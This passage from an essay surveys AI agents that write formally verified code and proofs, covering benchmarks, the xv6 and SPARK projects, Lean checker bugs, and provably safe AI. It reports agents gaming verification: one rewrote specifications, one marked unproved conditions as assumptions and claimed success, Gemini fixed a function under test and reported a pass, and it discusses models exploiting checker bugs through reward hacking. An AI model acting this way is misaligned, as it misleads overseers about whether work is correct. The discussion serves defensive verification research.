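Each task had a limit of $30 and three hours, and the agents worked without human help. The differences between methods are modest, and each method ran only once. On Lean4Commit0, P3 led the next-best method by five libraries. But P3 also came first with the other three models on all three benchmarks, so its lead is unlikely to be due to chance. On the most expensive quarter of tasks, P3 cost 3–40% less than the cheaper of the two main alternatives. Li and colleagues attribute much of the extra cost of writing code first to agents that had to discard both the program and the proof and start again.

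The Lean4Commit0 scores are low because each task contains several functions that must work together. For example, after one function stores a setting, another must retrieve it. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested this more extensively with 43 software projects and 2,705 specifications. Agents had 90 minutes per attempt. The best agent, GPT-5.5 at a high effort setting, completed 27 projects when it wrote both the code and the proofs, and 25 when it was given the code. In the code-and-proof tests, the cost per completed project ranged from $106 to $464, depending on the model and settings.

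The same agent satisfied 87% of the individual specifications. Its failures clustered in projects where many proofs depended on a few shared invariants that the agent never found. If the failures had been spread evenly, almost no project would be complete, because projects had an average of 63 specifications each. The models in this test are all older than the one that solved VeriContest, so current agents may do better.

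Letting the AI choose the program can also make its task too easy. In five cases, an agent on Vero replaced an efficient algorithm with a simpler, slower one that satisfied the same specifications. Li and colleagues found that models could satisfy some specifications with exponential-time programs, so they added explicit instructions about speed.

### Writing the specification too

Some experiments start from an ordinary description of what the software should do. In *Trustworthy Software Project Generation*, Fang and Xiong (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.7 to write an interpreter for the 47 basic instructions of a RISC-V processor. The model wrote the specifications, code and proofs in Rocq, and another tool translated the code into C++.

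For a jump instruction, the specifications require the program to go to the right address, save the return address and leave everything else unchanged. The model produced 1,859 lines of Rocq in under 30 minutes, with no human help after it received the requirements. The interpreter passed 265 tests, though a language model also wrote the tests. A second attempt, with Dafny, failed to finish in the same time. Fang and Xiong think this was because Rocq shows which goals remain to be proved, while Dafny's solver often timed out.

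People guided the work much more closely in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026). The two MIT researchers used Claude Code to verify xv6, a small operating system kernel used for teaching. They designed the overall method and contributed heavily to the intermediate specifications, while agents wrote the proofs. One theorem states that when a user types `echo hello world`, the only possible output on the screen, apart from the system's usual messages, is `hello world` or an error.

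The project took 102 days and 6,058 human prompts. The subscriptions cost less than $3,000, and the team also paid for virtual machines. If both researchers worked eight hours every day, they spent about 15 minutes on each of the kernel's 6,657 lines of code. Kleppmann's figure for seL4 was half a day per line. The two projects proved different properties, and the xv6 team could build on methods that didn't exist in 2009, so AI doesn't account for the whole difference.

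The xv6 proof has about 1.6 million lines, or 240 per line of code, compared with 23 per line for seL4. Its length matters less when agents maintain it. Each time the team changed the kernel, an agent repaired the proofs within several hours. The work also uncovered 11 bugs in xv6, including one that let the processor run leftover instructions from an earlier program after loading a new one.

Agents sometimes changed the specifications to make the proofs easier. Kaashoek and Zeldovich made this less common by keeping specifications and proofs in separate files. Late in the project, they discovered that their theorem about recovering from power failures was useless, because it assumed that the disk returned to its original contents at every restart. An agent had recorded the problem in a long design document that the researchers hadn't read in full.

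### Defects that passed the prover

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote and verified in SPARK, a subset of the language Ada designed for verification. The July 2026 collection includes encryption routines, network protocols and a chat program. Philipp, who works at the German company secunet, used GPT-5.5 and later Claude Opus 4.8. A human supervisor set the direction and reviewed the results but wrote no code or proofs for the AI's modules.

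SPARK's verifier, GNATprove, proved all 49,280 verification conditions for 77,700 lines of code. A person wrote the code for one data structure, which accounts for 1,800 of the lines and 5,039 of the conditions. The proofs establish that a few basic routines, such as the SHA-2 hash functions and AES encryption, compute the right results. For the network protocols and the encryption schemes designed to resist quantum computers, they mostly show only that the code has no run-time errors such as overflow and out-of-bounds memory access.

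Philipp estimates, from a single comparison, that supervising the agents took 20 to 40 times less work than comparable verification by hand. A junior developer had needed about six weeks, or 240 hours, to write a version of the encryption scheme FrodoKEM and prove it free of run-time errors. Supervising the AI's version took about six hours, which is 40 times less, or about 20 times less when time for review and for preparing the agent's instructions is included. FrodoKEM and two other supervised modules together took about 16 hours and €150 in model fees. Philipp calls the comparison "illustrative only", and it does not measure the work of proving that such software computes the right results.

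Two serious defects passed every proof:

- **The FrodoKEM encoder** always packed two bits of a message into each number. This is correct for the smallest version of the scheme but wrong for the larger ones. The proofs covered only run-time errors, and packing the wrong number of bits doesn't cause one. Published test values for the larger versions exposed the mistake.
- **The SSH program**, which creates encrypted connections, combined the inputs to its key calculation in the wrong order. The standard requires hash(K, H, X, session), but the program computed hash(K, X, H, session). No specification stated the correct order, so the prover had nothing to check. The connection appeared to start normally, but the first encrypted message failed when the program communicated with OpenSSH, a widely used independent version. Two copies of the faulty program would have calculated the same wrong keys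 and might never have revealed the mistake.

GNATprove's proofs also don't cover leaks through timing, so Philipp added separate timing tests for several of the encryption routines.

An agent also tried to get around the prover. While working on the encryption scheme ML-KEM, it marked conditions it couldn't prove as assumptions, which GNATprove accepted as true. The agent then reported success, but a human reviewer noticed. After Philipp banned this, the agent excluded parts of the code from verification instead. Banning such exclusions automatically would have been impractical because some code, such as the part that handles network connections, legitimately needs them. *Fewer Assumptions by Design* (2026) describes a similar problem in Verus, which reported programs as verified even though assumptions and unproved lemmas concealed weak specifications.

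## What changes when an AI supplies both the code and the proof

Necula and Lee designed proof-carrying code for producers that nobody trusts, so in principle it needs no change when the producer is an AI system. The case for running an AI's program on the strength of its proof has four premises:

1. The checker is sound, meaning that it accepts a proof only if the theorem holds in the formal model.
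2. The specification captures what people want.
3. The formal model matches the machine in every respect that affects the specification.
4. The proof is about the code that the machine runs.

If all four are true, the program does what people wanted. This holds regardless of who wrote the program or why, because even a careless or hostile AI cannot obtain a valid proof of a property that its program lacks. Kleppmann argues that hallucination doesn't matter either, because the checker rejects any invalid proof.

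The producer's motives still matter. Many programs can satisfy the same specification, and a hostile producer can choose the one that does the most harm in ways the specification doesn't rule out. It can also look for a false premise to exploit, whereas an honest producer would benefit from one only by accident.

### A specification that an empty list satisfies

Suppose someone wants a function that sorts a list of numbers, and specifies only that the output is sorted:

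```
for all positions i < j in sort(xs):   sort(xs)[i] ≤ sort(xs)[j]
```

If a specification requires only that the output be sorted, an AI can satisfy it with a function that always returns the empty list. The proof is one line long because an empty list has no pair of elements that could be out of order, and the checker correctly accepts it.

The obvious repairs leave other loopholes. Here is what each version allows for the input [2, 1, 2]:

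| The output must be sorted, and must also have | A permitted output |
|---|---|
| nothing else | [] |
| the same length as the input | [0, 0, 0] |
| the same length and the same set of values | [1, 1, 2] |
| each value as often as the input has it | [1, 2, 2] only |

The repaired specification therefore needs a second line:

```
for all values v:   count(v, sort(xs)) = count(v, xs)
```

Now only one output is possible for each input. The smallest value must come first, repeated as many times as it occurs in the input, then the next smallest, and so on. Proving that the output is unique establishes that the producer has no choice about the result.

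The producer still chooses whatever the specification leaves open. A program that tries every ordering until it finds a sorted one meets the specification, but it could be far too slow, since a list of 20 different numbers has about 2.4 quintillion orderings. If the program sorts job applicants by score, the specification allows any order among applicants with equal scores, so the program could always put a favoured applicant first among them.

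If a person writes both lines and the definition of `count`, the AI has no influence over what it must prove. If the AI writes them, a person has to review the definitions as well as the two lines, because an AI that defined `count` as 0 for every list could go back to returning the empty list. Reviewers can test a specification on examples, and should find that this one accepts [1, 2, 2] and rejects the other three outputs in the table. They can also ask a second person or model to write a specification independently, then try to prove the two equivalent.

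Kleppmann expects AI to help by translating between formal and ordinary language, and thinks the risk of losing subtleties in translation is manageable. That seems right for sorting, where the whole specification fits in two lines. A requirement that nobody wrote down, like the order of the inputs in the SSH program's key calculation, is harder to notice.

### Numbers that overflow and code that nobody proved

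A formal model can leave out something that matters. The newsletter Computer Things gives the example of binary search, which finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly looking at the middle of the remaining range. Programmers had argued that it was correct by treating whole numbers as if they could be any size, but many programming languages use numbers with a fixed number of bits. The usual way to find the middle is to add the first and last positions in the range and halve the result. If those positions are 1,500,000,000 and 2,000,000,000, the sum is 3,500,000,000, which is too large for a signed 32-bit number and wraps around to −794,967,296. Half of that is a negative position, outside the list. Adding half the difference between the two positions to the lower one avoids the problem.

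Lean itself had a mismatch of this kind. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a very short "proof" that Lean 4.33.1 marked as checked. The security company found the flaw while testing a new code review method with GPT-5.6. The flaw was outside Lean's core proof checker, in a function that extracts part of a string. The compiled function did not always match its formal definition. Because Lean lets a proof run compiled code and accept the result, such a mismatch can allow a false theorem to be proved.

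Hardware can also behave differently from the model. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads some memory cells so often that it changes the contents of others nearby. Even if a proof correctly shows that the program never writes to those cells in the model, their contents can still change on the real chip.

Even with a perfect model, the proof has to be about the right code. An AI may rewrite a complicated program in a simpler form and prove the simpler version correct. In one trial, an early version of Google's Gemini was asked to write a test for a deliberately flawed sorting function. It corrected the function and then reported that the test had passed. Necula's design prevents this substitution because the consumer computes the verification condition from the code it received.

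Larger products often combine proved and unproved code. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) describes a dispute over five vulnerabilities that the company reported in the encryption libraries of another firm, Cryspen. Cryspen replied that nobody had yet found a bug in its verified code. Even if that is correct, users run the whole library, so they are still exposed to flaws in the unverified code. Similarly, the defects reported in lean-zip, an AI-written and verified compression program, were in Lean's runtime and in a parser without a specification, according to *Who Watches the Watchers*.

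### A producer that wants any accepted proof

Proof checkers have bugs like other software. An honest producer starts from a theorem it believes and builds the proof from ordinary steps, so it is unlikely to trigger a rare bug. If it does, the theorem is probably true anyway. Special J's false typing rule remained in place for more than three years under these conditions.

A producer whose only goal is acceptance has a reason to exploit bugs in the checker. If its theorem is false, a bug is the only way to succeed. If the theorem is true but hard to prove, exploiting a bug may still be easier than proving it. One bug is often enough to attach an accepted proof to any program, because a producer that can prove "false" can prove any statement.

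Training can create such a producer without anyone intending it. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward. Proof checkers are attractive for this because they can grade answers automatically. But if the model happens to exploit a bug that makes the checker accept an invalid proof, training rewards that proof just as it would a valid one. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* warns that this could produce models skilled at deceiving people as well as checkers.

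Lean's manual distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit bugs or mislead the reader. It treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. This is sensible because a host cannot observe how a model came to write a proof.

### Separate statements, axiom bans and second checkers

Checking a hostile Lean file takes some care because the file can run programs while Lean processes it. It can change what the notation for a theorem means, so that the theorem a reader sees isn't the one Lean proves. It can also alter files on the disk, including Lean itself. Lean's *Comparator* describes a tool that deals with these dangers:

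1. The consumer writes the theorem's statement in a file of its own.
2. Comparator processes the producer's file in a sandbox and exports the definitions and proofs as plain data, which cannot run anything.
3. It confirms that the theorem, and every definition the theorem uses, is the same in both files.
4. It confirms that the proof uses only permitted axioms, normally the three standard ones.
5. Lean's core checker checks the proof. The consumer can also require approval from nanoda, an independent checker written in another language.

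The separate statement stops an AI from weakening the specification or redefining `count`. The ban on other axioms stops it from assuming what it was supposed to prove, and also catches unfinished proofs, because Lean records each gap as an axiom.

These protections weaken if the consumer lets the producer fill in part of the statement. Suppose the task is to settle a conjecture *Q* by supplying an answer *A*, either "true" or "false", and proving that *Q* and *A* are equivalent. An AI can define *A* as *Q* itself. The equivalence is then trivial to prove, and comparator accepts the proof. Comparator's developers therefore require an additional check, possibly by a person, whenever the producer fills in a definition.

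A list of axioms can also be incomplete. The proof assistant Rocq has a setting that turns off one of its safeguards against paradoxes. VulnCheck's *Coq and Rocq Prover Print Assumptions Omits Unsafe Universe Checking* describes how a module can use this setting to prove "false" and then pass the result on without the record that the safeguard was off. Rocq's command for listing assumptions then shows nothing suspicious, but its separate checker rejects the compiled file.

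### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Both Lean's core checker and a week-old version of nanoda accepted the disproof.

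In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes the developers' account that two unrelated bugs made this possible. Lean's core checker didn't check the types in one part of certain definitions. Nanoda did check that part, but it had a bug affecting expressions that read a field from a data structure. The proof passed both checkers because the part that the core checker skipped contained an expression that nanoda wrongly accepted. Nanoda's developer had fixed the nanoda bug a week earlier. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence, but couldn't rule out that the model had seen the bug report.

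Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "false" on 28 July, and Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after the report. They confirmed in the 2026 release notes for Lean 4.32.2 that the bug could get past comparator. The disproof was partly a publicity stunt for Kumar's company, which uses Candle, a proof checker that has itself been proved correct. Reviewers, including Claude, could see that the Collatz proof relied on a cheat.

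AI systems helped find several other bugs in Lean that summer. Lean's notes (2026) for version 4.32.1 credit Patrick Hulin and GPT-5.6 Sol with one that comparator already guarded against. Lean's August notes (2026) list another that could get past comparator unless the consumer also used an independent checker. In September Lean's developers fixed three more, which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported using the company's internal models. Lean's September notes (2026) describe them:

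| What went wrong | Which checkers were safe |
|---|---|
| Whether the core checker treated two expressions as equal could depend on which expressions it had compared before | nanoda |
| A missing check let a proof extract data that it should not have been able to use | lean4lean, probably; nanoda had the same bug |
| A 32-bit counter overflowed and corrupted the checker's memory, on machines with at least 18 GB free | checkers that do not use Lean's runtime |

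The first bug in the table is a subtle one involving Lean's equality test, which never confirms a false equality but can fail to recognise a true one. It might confirm that *a* equals *b* and that *b* equals *c*, but fail to confirm that *a* equals *c*. The core checker stored earlier results in groups of equal expressions, so it would accept the third equality if it had already checked the first two, but reject it if it checked the third one first. A carefully built input used this inconsistency to create a definition whose type did not match its behaviour, and derived "false" from it. An OpenAI agent went on to build two different exploits.

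Other proof assistants have similar problems. Rocq requires every recursive function to finish, because one that ran forever could be used to prove anything. VulnCheck's *Guard Checker Accepts Fixpoint Passed as a Higher-Order Argument* reports that Rocq versions before 9.2.0 could miss a recursive call when a function passed itself to another recursive function. Agda's developers had recorded 83 ways to prove "false" by January 2026, nine of them still open. In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Lawrence Paulson acknowledges that people have also found soundness bugs in Isabelle, which he created.

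Kleppmann's 2025 claim that it was "virtually impossible to sneak an invalid proof past the checker" was too optimistic for Lean. But the bugs in Lean's checker cast little doubt on honest proofs, because exploiting them takes deliberately strange input. A second checker also helped in most cases, if users kept it up to date.

A second checker helps less if it shares the first one's mistakes. Lean4lean had copied the official checker's treatment of the types involved in the Collatz bug, so it had the same bug. Lean's June slides (2026) describe a public arena where Lean's developers compare independent checkers, including nanobruijn, to expose such errors. Other developers are trying to prove lean4lean correct, as Cai and colleagues did for their eBPF checker. Such a proof would not rule out faults in the runtime, such as the counter overflow.

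### A bet on the next false proof

*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* describes a $256 bet between two specialists, Max and Thomas, on whether a false AI-generated proof will fool experts within a year. Max wins if an apparently important proof passes comparator and experienced Lean users take at least 48 hours to find the flaw. The flaw may be a bug in Lean or a subtly wrong statement.

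Max argues that reinforcement learning consistently produces models that cheat. It isn't clear whether OpenAI's models found all their bugs in deliberate searches or came across some while cheating. Thomas also expects more bugs and more cheating, but thinks experts will catch the false proofs quickly because they can safely examine the exported data in many ways, and an exploit tends to work against only one. For example, Lean rejects the malformed definition from the Collatz proof if someone writes it as ordinary source code. Thomas is more worried about a small trick hidden in millions of lines of otherwise normal proof.

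A host that installs programs automatically is in a weaker position than either of them assumes, because no expert will look at most of the proofs it receives. But it doesn't need a logic rich enough for all of modern mathematics. Most of Lean's troublesome features do little to help prove that a packet filter stays within its memory, so the host could use a much simpler proof language. A simpler language doesn't guarantee a correct checker, though, since BCF's checker had 13 bugs.

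### Proofs for completions, answers and agents' actions

Several proposals adapt proof-carrying code to language models. The closest to the original is *Vision Paper* (Kamran, Devanbu and Stanford, 2024), which proposes that a model completing a programmer's code also supply a safety proof. The user chooses from a fixed list of safety properties, such as "no file path contains `..`", so nobody has to write a new specification each time. All dangerous operations, such as opening or writing a file, go through a small set of functions. The chosen property becomes a precondition on those functions. The model has to prove that each call satisfies it, and gets up to five attempts.

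In the paper's only case study, GPT-4 had to write a function that adds a file name to the path `/home/user/documents/`. Its ordinary Python version accepted any name, so `../../../etc/passwd` would lead out of the folder to a system file. With the new method, GPT-4 wrote a Dafny version that passed verification on the first attempt, for about 11 cents.

This version is safe because it requires its caller to supply a name without `..`, so somebody still has to check the name before calling the function. Requirements can also contradict one another. If a model required the file name to be both empty and not empty, nobody could call the function, and Dafny would accept any claim about it. Kamran and colleagues confirmed that GPT-4's requirements did not contradict one another.

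Proof-carrying output extends the idea of proof-carrying code from programs to answers. *Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an authority publish a precise rule relating inputs to permitted outputs. An AI then supplies an answer with a proof that it follows the rule. Before acting on the answer, the user records a cryptographic commitment to the question, specification, answer, proof, time and version of the checker. The user reveals the proof only in an audit. Because of the record, no one can later deny what the AI concluded, and if someone finds a bug in one version of the checker, auditors could identify the decisions that relied on it.

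Avni and colleagues give a tax calculation as one example. The proof can show that the tax follows from the declared income under the published rules. It can't show that the declaration is true or that the rules match the intent of the law. Both problems are outside the scope of their work.

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) applies proofs to the individual actions of AI agents. The agent proposes an action, and a small Lean-checked program checks whether its preconditions hold before the action runs. In a test with a sandboxed file system, this blocked 67% of the injected unsafe actions, compared with 28% for a list of forbidden patterns, but the goal was at least 95%. It didn't block any legitimate deletions or similar actions. The remaining unsafe actions got through because the preconditions didn't cover them, so a better prover would not have helped.

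*Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix* presents a scenario in which AI agents sell one another new skills as code. A buyer wouldn't have to trust the seller, even a competitor, because the buyer's proof checker could establish that the code computes the right function, stays out of the buyer's other components, or doesn't leak secrets through its timing. A sandbox can usually enforce only the separation between components, and it may have to stop a misbehaving program partway through its work. Earlier code consumers lacked a reason to demand proofs, and this trade might give agents one.

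### Provably safe AI and the physical world

In *Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro apply the argument to powerful AI systems themselves, proposing to build them so that they provably meet requirements set by people. They expect AI to make this feasible by writing the proofs and by turning what neural networks have learned into code that people can verify. They would extend the proofs to hardware, so that it will not operate outside agreed limits. Their central point is that even a superintelligent system cannot do what is mathematically impossible.

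Andrew Dickson replied in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols, while the most serious harms would happen in the physical world. To prove that an AI system will not help cause a pandemic, someone would need a model of biology good enough to predict which molecules are dangerous to people, along with accurate data about the starting conditions. Nobody has such a model. Dickson also doubts that a producer can supply guarantees about physical systems for a recipient to check, as with proofs about programs. A recipient can check a program's proof against the program, but has to inspect a machine to find out whether it matches its description.

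Tegmark and Omohundro had already accepted part of this. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which they wrote with David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and others, proposes safety guarantees that hold only relative to a stated model of the world. The model can be inexact and allow for more outcomes than are really possible, as the eBPF verifier does with its ranges, although some safe systems will then be rejected. But it must not leave out any dangerous outcome, which is hard to confirm for something as complicated as a pandemic.

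A proof could show that the control software of a machine that makes DNA to order never produces a sequence on a list of dangerous ones. Biologists would still have to decide what belongs on the list, and an inspector would have to confirm that the machine runs the proved software and that nobody has bypassed it. Dickson's objection is therefore strong against a proof that an AI system will never cause serious harm, but much weaker against proofs of narrow limits, such as which files an agent can change or which orders a machine will accept.
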